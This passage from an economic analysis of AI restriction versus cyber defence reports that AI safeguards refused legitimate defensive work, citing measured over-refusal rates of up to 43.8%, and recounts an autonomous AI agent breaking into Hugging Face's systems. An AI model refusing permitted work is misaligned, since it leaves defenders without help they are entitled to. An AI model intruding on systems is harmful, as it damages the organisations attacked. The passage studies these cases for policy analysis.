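| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised | 10 | 5–20 |

The baseline inputs justify spending 15.8% of GDP every year until the risk is realised. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in 33.1% of them, and spending at least 1% of GDP is best in 65.1%. These results assume that the planner gives no weight to future generations. If the planner also values a future population the size of today's, the average rises to 18.4% and the share of simulations with zero spending falls to 15.0%. If the risk can instead be as high as 10%, the average is 20.7% and the share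 with zero spending is 12.8%.

Zero spending is best when a low risk coincides with ineffective measures. With the baseline inputs, for instance, spending nothing would be best if a year's GDP removed about a tenth of the removable risk instead of half. The averages depend heavily on ranges that Jones chose and that no data determine. The comparison between cases is more informative than the 8.1%, and it suggests that sceptics of large spending need to argue that the risk is very small or that little can be done about it.

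The model has a single spending variable, so it gives total spending but not how to divide it between restriction and defence. The parameter k describes whatever package of measures the money buys, and very different packages can cost the same. In the earlier example where each unit of either measure halves the loss, a 2% fall in the price of defence moves all the money from restriction to defence but hardly changes the total. Even if spending 8% of GDP is justified, the model therefore doesn't show whether the money should go to tighter limits on AI or to stronger defences.

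Jones also takes income as given, so the model leaves out the cost of any restriction that slows growth. Yet the paper's own benchmark is a cost of that kind, the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up in reduced activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. The model also includes a part of the risk, (1 − φ)δ₀, that no spending can remove. This is different from the irreducible loss above, which restriction can reduce but defence cannot.

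Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If one success is enough and these estimates are roughly right, the expected number of successes is far below one, so restriction and defence are substitutes over the period the estimates cover.

### Layers that fail together

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, do divide the total. They distinguish prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps enough people alive to recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

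p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Restricting an AI model belongs to prevention. Downstream defence can belong to any layer, from securing a laboratory's computers to storing food.

Halving any factor halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor the next sum of money could reduce by the largest proportion. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on response. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, each becomes harder to improve as spending on it grows, so a large enough budget should cover all three. The layers are complementary in the everyday sense, but they are economic substitutes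 because the factors multiply.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds a similar chain for AI by multiplying the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it then takes over, and that the takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The chain has no separate factor for recovery after a bad takeover. If that omission is right, resilience does little against this risk, and money is better spent on the earlier steps in the chain.

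The three factors can be multiplied even if the layers do not fail independently, because g and e are already conditional on the earlier failures. The halving advice, however, assumes that strengthening one layer does not change the other factors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered interactions between layers.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. Now half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a war, which occurs 5% of the time and disables all three, while the rest remain independent. The layers then fail together about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. Halving the prevention failures that do not come from the shared cause would barely change the probability of extinction. It would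 lower c from 10% to 7.5% but raise g from 53% to 68%, because the threats that still get past prevention would mostly be the ones that defeat all three layers.

Restricting AI may select attackers in the same way. If account checks keep out amateurs, the people who evade them will be more skilled on average and more likely to beat the next defence. Attackers' success rates measured before the restriction would then make the combination of restriction and defence look safer than it is.

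There are good reasons to expect shared causes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention and recovery may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure, and that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same AI models. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Traffic had been diverted to the airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion meant that planes were taxiing on the runway, which they normally didn't do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, criticises the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which accidents happen when random holes in several layers line up. It argues that risk depends on how a system is built, and that designing a hazard out is better than controlling it.

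*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same seven conditions, and found a large overlap. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods, including training on human ratings of a model's answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable if a model generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways. Restriction may therefore contain fewer independent layers than it seems to, although the findings rest on Dung and Mai's own reasoning, which they call exploratory. Because the analysis concerns ways of training a model, it provides little evidence on whether restriction and downstream defence fail together.

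Restriction and defence are more likely to fail together if both use AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Agents running the same model are even less independent, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forecasting differs considerably from detecting attacks, but a developer's misuse filter and a company's email filter could plausibly miss the same message for similar reasons.

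*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard, without any real dependence between the models. A message that is hard for every filter still gets past both layers, so the danger is the same as if the filters were dependent, but buying a filter from another supplier will not help.

When layers share a cause of failure, the best choice may be a less reliable layer that fails for different reasons. Dung and Mai make this argument about safety research. In the made-up case, replacing one of the three layers with an independent one that fails 30% of the time, three times as often as the original, would lower the chance that all three fail from 5% to 1.6%.

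## Restriction as time for defenders to prepare

Restriction and defence can also be complements because restriction gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a developer keeps a capability from attackers for six months. The delay prevents harm if software companies spend those months repairing the flaws that attackers would have used. Otherwise, the same attacks happen six months later. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work, so cheaper and faster defence could justify more restriction.

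### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made a version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had recently argued that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

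Toner's objection depends on the difference between two kinds of target. A *frontier target* is the most advanced AI at any given time. Training it takes more computing power every year, so only a few organisations can do it, and governments can keep track of them. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to build, but the cost of reproducing the ability then falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

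She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants but eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Preventing AI misuse likewise means restricting fixed capabilities, so the price of restriction, r, rises every year for the same protection.

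Restriction of this kind therefore works only for a while. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*, and argues that society should use it to prepare. As illustrations, Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, suggests that operators of power grids and hospitals could rework their security, and that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery from large attacks. Many of these measures need no AI, so the buffer also helps defenders who have no access to the restricted model. The buffer is currently short in cybersecurity, where Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model lags the frontier by about half a year.

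Defenders can get more time to prepare if developers delay wide availability, for instance by keeping their best models private for some months, or if researchers forecast a dangerous capability earlier. Where possible, forecasting is less disruptive because it doesn't delay legitimate work.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, a new technique may suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators may be very hard to reform. Her argument covers only misuse. She is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and she finds some restrictions, such as export controls on advanced chips, more promising when they target the frontier.

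### The chance of a useful head start

Toner's argument supports a plan that contains both delay and defence, which makes them complements in the everyday sense. Whether faster defence also calls for longer delay depends on a race between defenders and attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a *defender-first window*, in which a developer gives a model to selected defenders first and releases it to everyone later. The window succeeds if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release, and before attackers get an equivalent model by some other route, such as theft or a foreign release. The chance of success is

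μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, and λ is the rate at which attackers obtain an equivalent model. Defenders take 1/μ years on average and attackers take 1/λ. The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the public release never came. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

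In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Making it longer would hardly help, because even an unlimited window succeeds only 11.1% of the time.

The value of a little more time is the derivative of the formula with respect to τ:

μ exp(−(μ + λ)τ)

Differentiating this with respect to μ gives the cross effect between the length of the window and the speed of defence:

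exp(−(μ + λ)τ) × (1 − μτ)

The first factor is always positive, so the whole expression has the same sign as 1 − μτ. Faster deployment makes defenders more likely to finish during the extra time, but also more likely to have finished before it starts. The first effect is larger when the window is shorter than the average deployment time, 1/μ, so longer windows and faster deployment are complements in that case and substitutes when the window is longer.

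With a six-month window (τ = 0.5) and attackers who need a year on average (λ = 1), the figures are:

| Average time to deploy | μ | Chance of success | Marginal value of the window, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 18% | 0.24 |
| 6 months | 2 | 52% | 0.45 |
| 3 months | 4 | 73% | 0.33 |

An extra week would raise the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points for the slowest defenders, 0.9 for the middle group and 0.6 for the fastest.

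The chance of success always rises with defenders' speed, μ. A developer who can only choose between a six-month window and none therefore has more reason to choose the window when defenders are faster. The effect of defenders' speed changes sign only for a developer who chooses the window's length.

To illustrate that choice, suppose that a successful head start is worth 10, each year of delay costs 1, and attackers again need a year on average. The best window is then:

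| Average time to deploy | Best window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | 0% |
| 5 years | 7 months | 8% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 27% |
| 1 year | 14 months | 45% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 78% |
| 1.5 months | 6 months | 88% |

Restricting AI to give defenders time to prepare is not worthwhile if they are very slow. Help that cuts their deployment time from ten years to one should lengthen the restriction period, and help that cuts it further should shorten it.

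Restriction can also slow attackers down, for example through better protection against theft of the model. If the developer plans no public release, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ). Raising the attackers' average time from one year to two increases this chance by 8 percentage points if defenders need ten years, 17 if they need one year, and 9 if they need three months. The gain from a small slowdown is largest when attackers and defenders are equally fast.

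Commey's formula includes only the head start that restriction gives defenders. Delay also postpones attacks, which is worth something even if defenders do nothing, but worth less when defences are good. In this respect, restriction and defence are substitutes. The formula also treats deployment as a single event and leaves out faulty fixes and leaks from the selected defenders. The wider model includes the defenders whom restriction shuts out. Nobody has measured μ or λ directly, and Commey presents the numbers as illustrations.

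### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem long before AI. When they find a flaw, they must decide how long to keep it secret while the vendor writes a fix. Arora, Telang and Xu derived the delay that is best for society. Commey points out that their problem has the same structure as a defender-first window. The vendor's patch corresponds to the defenders' deployment, and the risk that someone else finds the flaw corresponds to the risk that attackers get an equivalent model.

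By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, may shorten the wait after a patch if the details are already public, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. The formula supports shortening the wait in the first case, since secrecy achieves little once attackers know about the flaw. It also supports lengthening the wait in the second, unless the patch spreads so slowly that extra time barely helps.

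A deadline can also affect how fast vendors work. In Commey's formula, μ does not depend on τ, but a vendor who bears only part of the harm from attacks has a reason to put off patching until the deadline is near. A longer window may therefore slow deployment. Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, so that public release does not come before anyone is ready. But defenders have less reason to hurry if slow work gives them more time, so a milestone probably needs a final date as well.

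Publishing a fix can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

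The Firefox result affects how μ should be interpreted, because defenders have finished only when users have installed the fix. Since λ can jump as soon as the fix is public, delivering fixes to users faster may be worth more than writing them faster.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried a defender-first window on a large scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and build attacks on them by itself. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. In May it allowed the partners to share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, so that organisations outside the programme could benefit (Quartz, 2026).

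The head start lasted roughly four to six months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first offered it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models with similar capabilities had arrived.

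Early results came quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was also using the model to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) tracks that work on a public dashboard, which showed these totals on 2 November:

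| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages overlap only partly, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review. Finding flaws was clearly faster than reviewing and fixing them. Anthropic says human review limits the rate, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to design patches. The problem extends beyond Glasswing. E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (2026) reported that the US government's acting chief information security officer warned in August of a record backlog of unfixed flaws.

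These totals allow a rough estimate of μ. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But the programme was only weeks old, so that average may have left out slow patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws were still unpatched more than five months later. At a constant patch rate, that implies an average time to patch of about eleven months or more.

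The estimate could be too high, because maintainers sometimes patch quietly and some of the 1,596 reports were probably duplicates. If a fifth to a quarter were duplicates, as in Anthropic's later records, the average falls to seven or eight months. The estimate could also be too low, because many users may not have installed the patches. Even seven or eight months is longer than the head start, so open-source software is in the range where faster patching makes a longer window more valuable.

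A much lower count of fixes has shaped the public debate. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. That is 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but most of those are candidates that nobody has reviewed. The ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. About 4% of the remaining 5,276 were fixed.

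The ledger lists 217 fixes and the dashboard lists 629 patches, although both come from the same scanning programme. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in September, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic's glossary in *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched once a patch has landed after the report, but Anthropic does not explain the gap. A delay in updating the ledger could account for part of it, since Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes.

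Neither total includes the flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the 217 marked as fixed in the entire ledger. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The 217 fixes therefore don't cover all of Glasswing, and Anthropic has not published a total for the partners' fixes.

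Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. Anthropic says open-source fixes take longer because they require coordination with volunteer maintainers. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so those fixes did not depend on exclusive access to Mythos Preview.

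The same delay therefore helps some defenders more than others. A company that patches within weeks gains little from a sixth month of delay. A volunteer project with a year's backlog gains more from extra time, but it may gain most from people who can check reports and write patches. Aspen Digital makes a related complaint that government has prioritized restricting models over helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves.

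The benefit also depends on how serious the flaws are. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers have been more sceptical. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These results are weak evidence about other projects, because curl is only one project and its reports came through a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers. In the wider set that Garrity examined, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

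VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers would also exploit few flaws if defenders had a successful head start, because attackers cannot easily use flaws that defenders repair first.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Many serious flaws became public in October, soon after the head start ended, and some commentators called the month "Black October". The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, leaked before a fix was ready. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) described a flaw in 12 years of releases of GitLab, a software development platform. Kovacs's *Microsoft Patches Record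 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (2026) reported that Microsoft repaired a record 1,413 flaws in its monthly update. According to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

These numbers measure discovery, and more discovery can be good or bad for defenders. The GitLab flaw had been there for 12 years, and attackers could have found it at any time. Disclosure let customers remove it but also showed attackers where to look. The incidents also differed in kind. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists, among others, PHP2Shell, a bug in a basic software library, and a set of Linux flaws that someone accidentally posted in the wrong group chat. The timing of the incidents alone does not connect them to GLM-5.3 or to the end of the head start.

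Counts of exploited flaws are a closer measure of harm than counts of disclosures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's security researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. They also counted 141 exploited flaws from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 210, an increase of two thirds, so exploitation seems to be growing more slowly than disclosure. But the data end in August, so we can learn little from them about what happened once attackers could use an equivalent model.

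The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that are already public, rather than to a large number of new ones. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began using a different GitLab flaw in September, one day after its disclosure. For such flaws, a defender-first window helps only if the fix reaches users almost immediately.

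Faster defence can also cause damage. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within a week, and Hendrix and Faler report suspicions that hurried patches caused them. If so, the price of faster defence, d, should include the damage from bad patches.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to Glasswing's value. Some weeks before the October wave, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, since little visible harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3. After the wave, Lambert largely stood by this argument but was less sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive adjustment ahead.

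Defenders had been patching for months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, which complicates the comparison. Harm may have been limited because the capability was less dangerous than many people feared, or because defenders had already fixed many of the flaws attackers would have used. Researchers could help separate these explanations by running GLM-5.3 against the April and September versions of the same programs. If it broke into far more of the April versions, the delay probably prevented some harm.

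## When restriction also withholds AI from defenders

Mozilla could search Firefox for flaws with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it access. Software companies outside the programme had to use weaker tools. This restriction hampers attackers, but it also makes defence more expensive for everyone without access, so the price of defence, d, rises with the amount of restriction, x. c_xy is therefore positive in the earlier test for joint costs, which makes restriction and defence stronger substitutes.

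The higher price can cancel the whole benefit of restriction. In the example where each measure divides the loss, suppose society buys the best amount of defence for a given x. Harm and defence spending then add up to

2√(Md/(1 + x)) − d

A restriction that halves the number of attempts doubles 1 + x. If it also doubles d, the square root does not change. The table shows this for M = 1,000 and leaves out the cost of the restriction itself.

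| Attempts | Price of defence, d | Remaining harm | Harm plus defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 31.6 | 62.2 |
| Half | 1 | 22.4 | 43.7 |
| Half | 1.5 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Half | 2 | 31.6 | 61.2 |
| Half | 3 | 38.7 | 74.5 |

Once the price of defence has roughly doubled, this restriction would not be worth having even if it were free.

### How refusals raise the cost of defence

Attackers and defenders often send AI models similar material, so safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the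 log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The intruder faced no such obstacle. As Commey recounts, OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how long the refusals delayed the defenders. Hugging Face does not consider the incident an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. That is practical only if developers keep releasing capable open-weight models.

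In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on a larger scale. They used 2,390 requests from a college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three AI models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software, but zero for requests to read logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing those statements lowered the rate on the same tasks to 13.7%.

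The three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

We can convert a refusal rate into a price increase if we know what the work costs without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a refused task costs five times as much by hand as with AI. A refusal rate of 12.2% then raises the average price of defence by about half, which cancels about half of the benefit of halving attempts in the table. At a refusal rate of 43.8%, the price is 2.75 times the original, and society would be better off without the restriction.

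Restriction especially harms defenders when they need to attack their own systems. Companies have long paid testers to break in and report how they did it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders now need AI agents for this, because ordinary searches for flaws do not predict which ones attackers will use. A developer who removes a model's hacking skills also removes this defensive use. Zhuo and colleagues would instead confine such agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train agents that can only defend.

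*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that restriction makes society less safe overall. Attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, where the provider can watch and block them, and open-weight models are only a few months behind. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. Saxe therefore favours wide access to hosted models, with monitoring for abuse. The argument depends on attackers getting an equivalent model sooner than the defenders who lack access.

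### Whom restriction delays

Commey analyses that question in a model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a restricted model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, buy access through intermediaries, or use a foreign model. Opportunistic misusers do harm mainly when access is easy. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

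The developer chooses among four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from released weights, but the safeguards still deter some casual misuse.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and distributed defenders each wait a random time for an equivalent model, averaging 1/λ_S years for the adversaries and 1/λ_D years for the defenders. In Commey's baseline, these averages are 1.05 and 1.43 years. Future use is discounted at a rate ρ, so a group with rate λ loses 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years of use compared with immediate release. With ρ at 0.35, the adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and the defenders lose 0.95. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when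 λ_S is greater than λ_D.

That condition is not enough to decide whether to release the model, because it leaves out opportunistic misusers, who have few other ways to get one. Immediate release raises the chance that a group has the model after one year by e^(−λ). At the baseline, the increase is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders and close to 100 for opportunists. Release can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries would need five years on average to get the model without release and defenders would need eight months, release adds 82 points for adversaries and only 22 for defenders.

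To find when release becomes better than control, Commey uses a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability. Let G be the harm per year that sophisticated adversaries do with the model, and K the amount by which control would beat release if they could never get an equivalent. Then

advantage of release = (G/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) − K

Under release the adversaries have the model at once, whatever λ_S is. Under control they do more harm the sooner they find an equivalent, so control loses value as λ_S rises. The two policies are equally good at the threshold

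λ* = ρz/(1 − z), where z = ρK/G

For example, if z is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.525, so release is better when sophisticated adversaries would take less than about 1.9 years on average to find an equivalent. If z is 0.8, release is better only when they would take less than about nine months. When z is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, control is better however fast the adversaries are. When z is zero or less, release is better even if they would never find an equivalent.

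Raising defenders' productivity lowers the threshold if release lets enough additional defenders take part. Commey measures participation with an index of defensive reach, which is 1.00 under open release and 0.18 under controlled access. After adjusting for friction from safeguards and the delay under controlled access, the baseline values are 0.87 and 0.12, so the condition holds easily. Higher productivity then reduces K and z. If z falls from 0.6 to 0.4, release becomes better even against adversaries who need up to 4.3 years.

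Better defence therefore supports less restriction, as in the cube-root example, but here the reason is that restriction stops productive defenders from using the AI.

### Which policy wins

Commey's full model drops the simplification. In it, a wide gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm, and the developer chooses the best length for the defender-first window, up to two years. The table gives each policy's baseline welfare, in arbitrary units, and the share of 2,048 input combinations in which it does best.

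| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries find an equivalent sooner than defenders do, but a period of restriction is still slightly better than immediate release. The best restriction period is 1.72 years, though Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is so close to the two-year limit.

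The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose for 13 inputs and are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges, 18.3% with the ranges in the table, and 32.3% with wide ones, nearly as many as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

Across the 2,048 combinations, the level of opportunistic misuse affects the result more than the adversaries' speed does. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.3% when the adversaries' speed is in the slowest quarter to 12.9% when it is in the fastest. A critic of restriction who shows only that sophisticated attackers have other options has therefore left out opportunistic misuse, which has more influence on the comparison.

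All of these inputs are illustrative. To apply the model to a real release, someone would have to measure how long sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each take to get an equivalent model, and how long defenders then take to turn it into working protection. They would also need to know how many additional attackers a public release would enable, how much protection wider participation adds, and how often safeguards block legitimate work.

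Existing data are an imperfect guide to these quantities. Commey points out that the lag between the releases of comparable closed and open-weight models is not the time that a particular group needs to get and use one. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which many small organisations would be unable to do.

### When better AI leads a firm to use less of it

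Access to AI can also make a company easier to hurt. A hospital that connects an AI system to its patient records gains a useful tool, but an attacker who takes over the system can reach the records too. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI, a, and how much to spend on securing it, s. Its profit is

(θ + w)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + s)] × vaθ − s

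Here θ is the AI's capability, w is how ready the firm is to make use of it, and v is how costly a breach would be given the firm's ability to contain one. The first two terms are the value of deployment after the cost of reorganising work. The fraction a/(a + s) is the chance of a breach, and vaθ is the damage. (Choi writes α, d, λ and μ for a, s, v and w, but some of those letters have other meanings here.)

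Choi assumes that firms give better systems more data and more freedom to act before their controls have caught up, so damage rises with capability in the model. Firms can avoid this by giving each system only the access it needs, in which case the results below do not apply.

One more unit of security spending reduces the expected loss by va²θ/(a + s)². Setting this equal to its cost of 1 gives the best spending:

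s = a(√(vθ) − 1)

The formula applies when vθ is above 1, and otherwise the firm spends nothing. Security spending rises in step with deployment, and each unit of deployment needs more of it as the AI improves. Putting the formula back into the profit function gives the best deployment:

a = θ + w + 1 − 2√(vθ)

Better AI raises the value of each unit of deployment, but it also raises the combined cost of breaches and security. If v is above 1, this cost grows faster than the value until θ reaches v, so up to that point the firm deploys less as AI improves.

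Choi sets v from the average cost of a data breach in each industry, which gives 2.00 for healthcare and 0.71 for retail. The table uses these values with w = 2 to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate how much AI either industry uses.

| Capability, θ | Healthcare: deployment | Healthcare: security spending | Retail: deployment | Retail: security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |
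| 1 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 2.46 | 3.63 | 2.49 |

As AI capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the healthcare firm cuts its deployment by a third and its profit falls from 1.13 to 0.50. Even at a capability of 4, its profit is 0.90, still below 1.13, so it would rather keep the old system. Lifting a restriction on better AI would not help this firm until it could contain breaches more cheaply.

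In the same model, a regulator's power to require better defence can be a substitute for restriction. Suppose a breach at a financial firm with v = 1.25 and θ = 2 costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. Without regulation, the firm chooses a deployment of 1.84. A regulator who can only cap deployment should set the cap at 0.26. If the regulator can also set security spending, the best deployment is about 0.53, twice as much.

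Choi's model leaves out AI that helps with defence, so it describes the use of AI in general operations better than the use of security tools. Still, a hospital with weak controls might hesitate to give an AI security agent unrestricted access to its network, for much the same reason.

### Giving access only to defenders

A developer might avoid much of this loss by giving the AI model to defenders and withholding it from everyone else. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make a strong formal case for doing so in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their model, a defender races to patch software flaws before an attacker can exploit them, in weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and build an attack.

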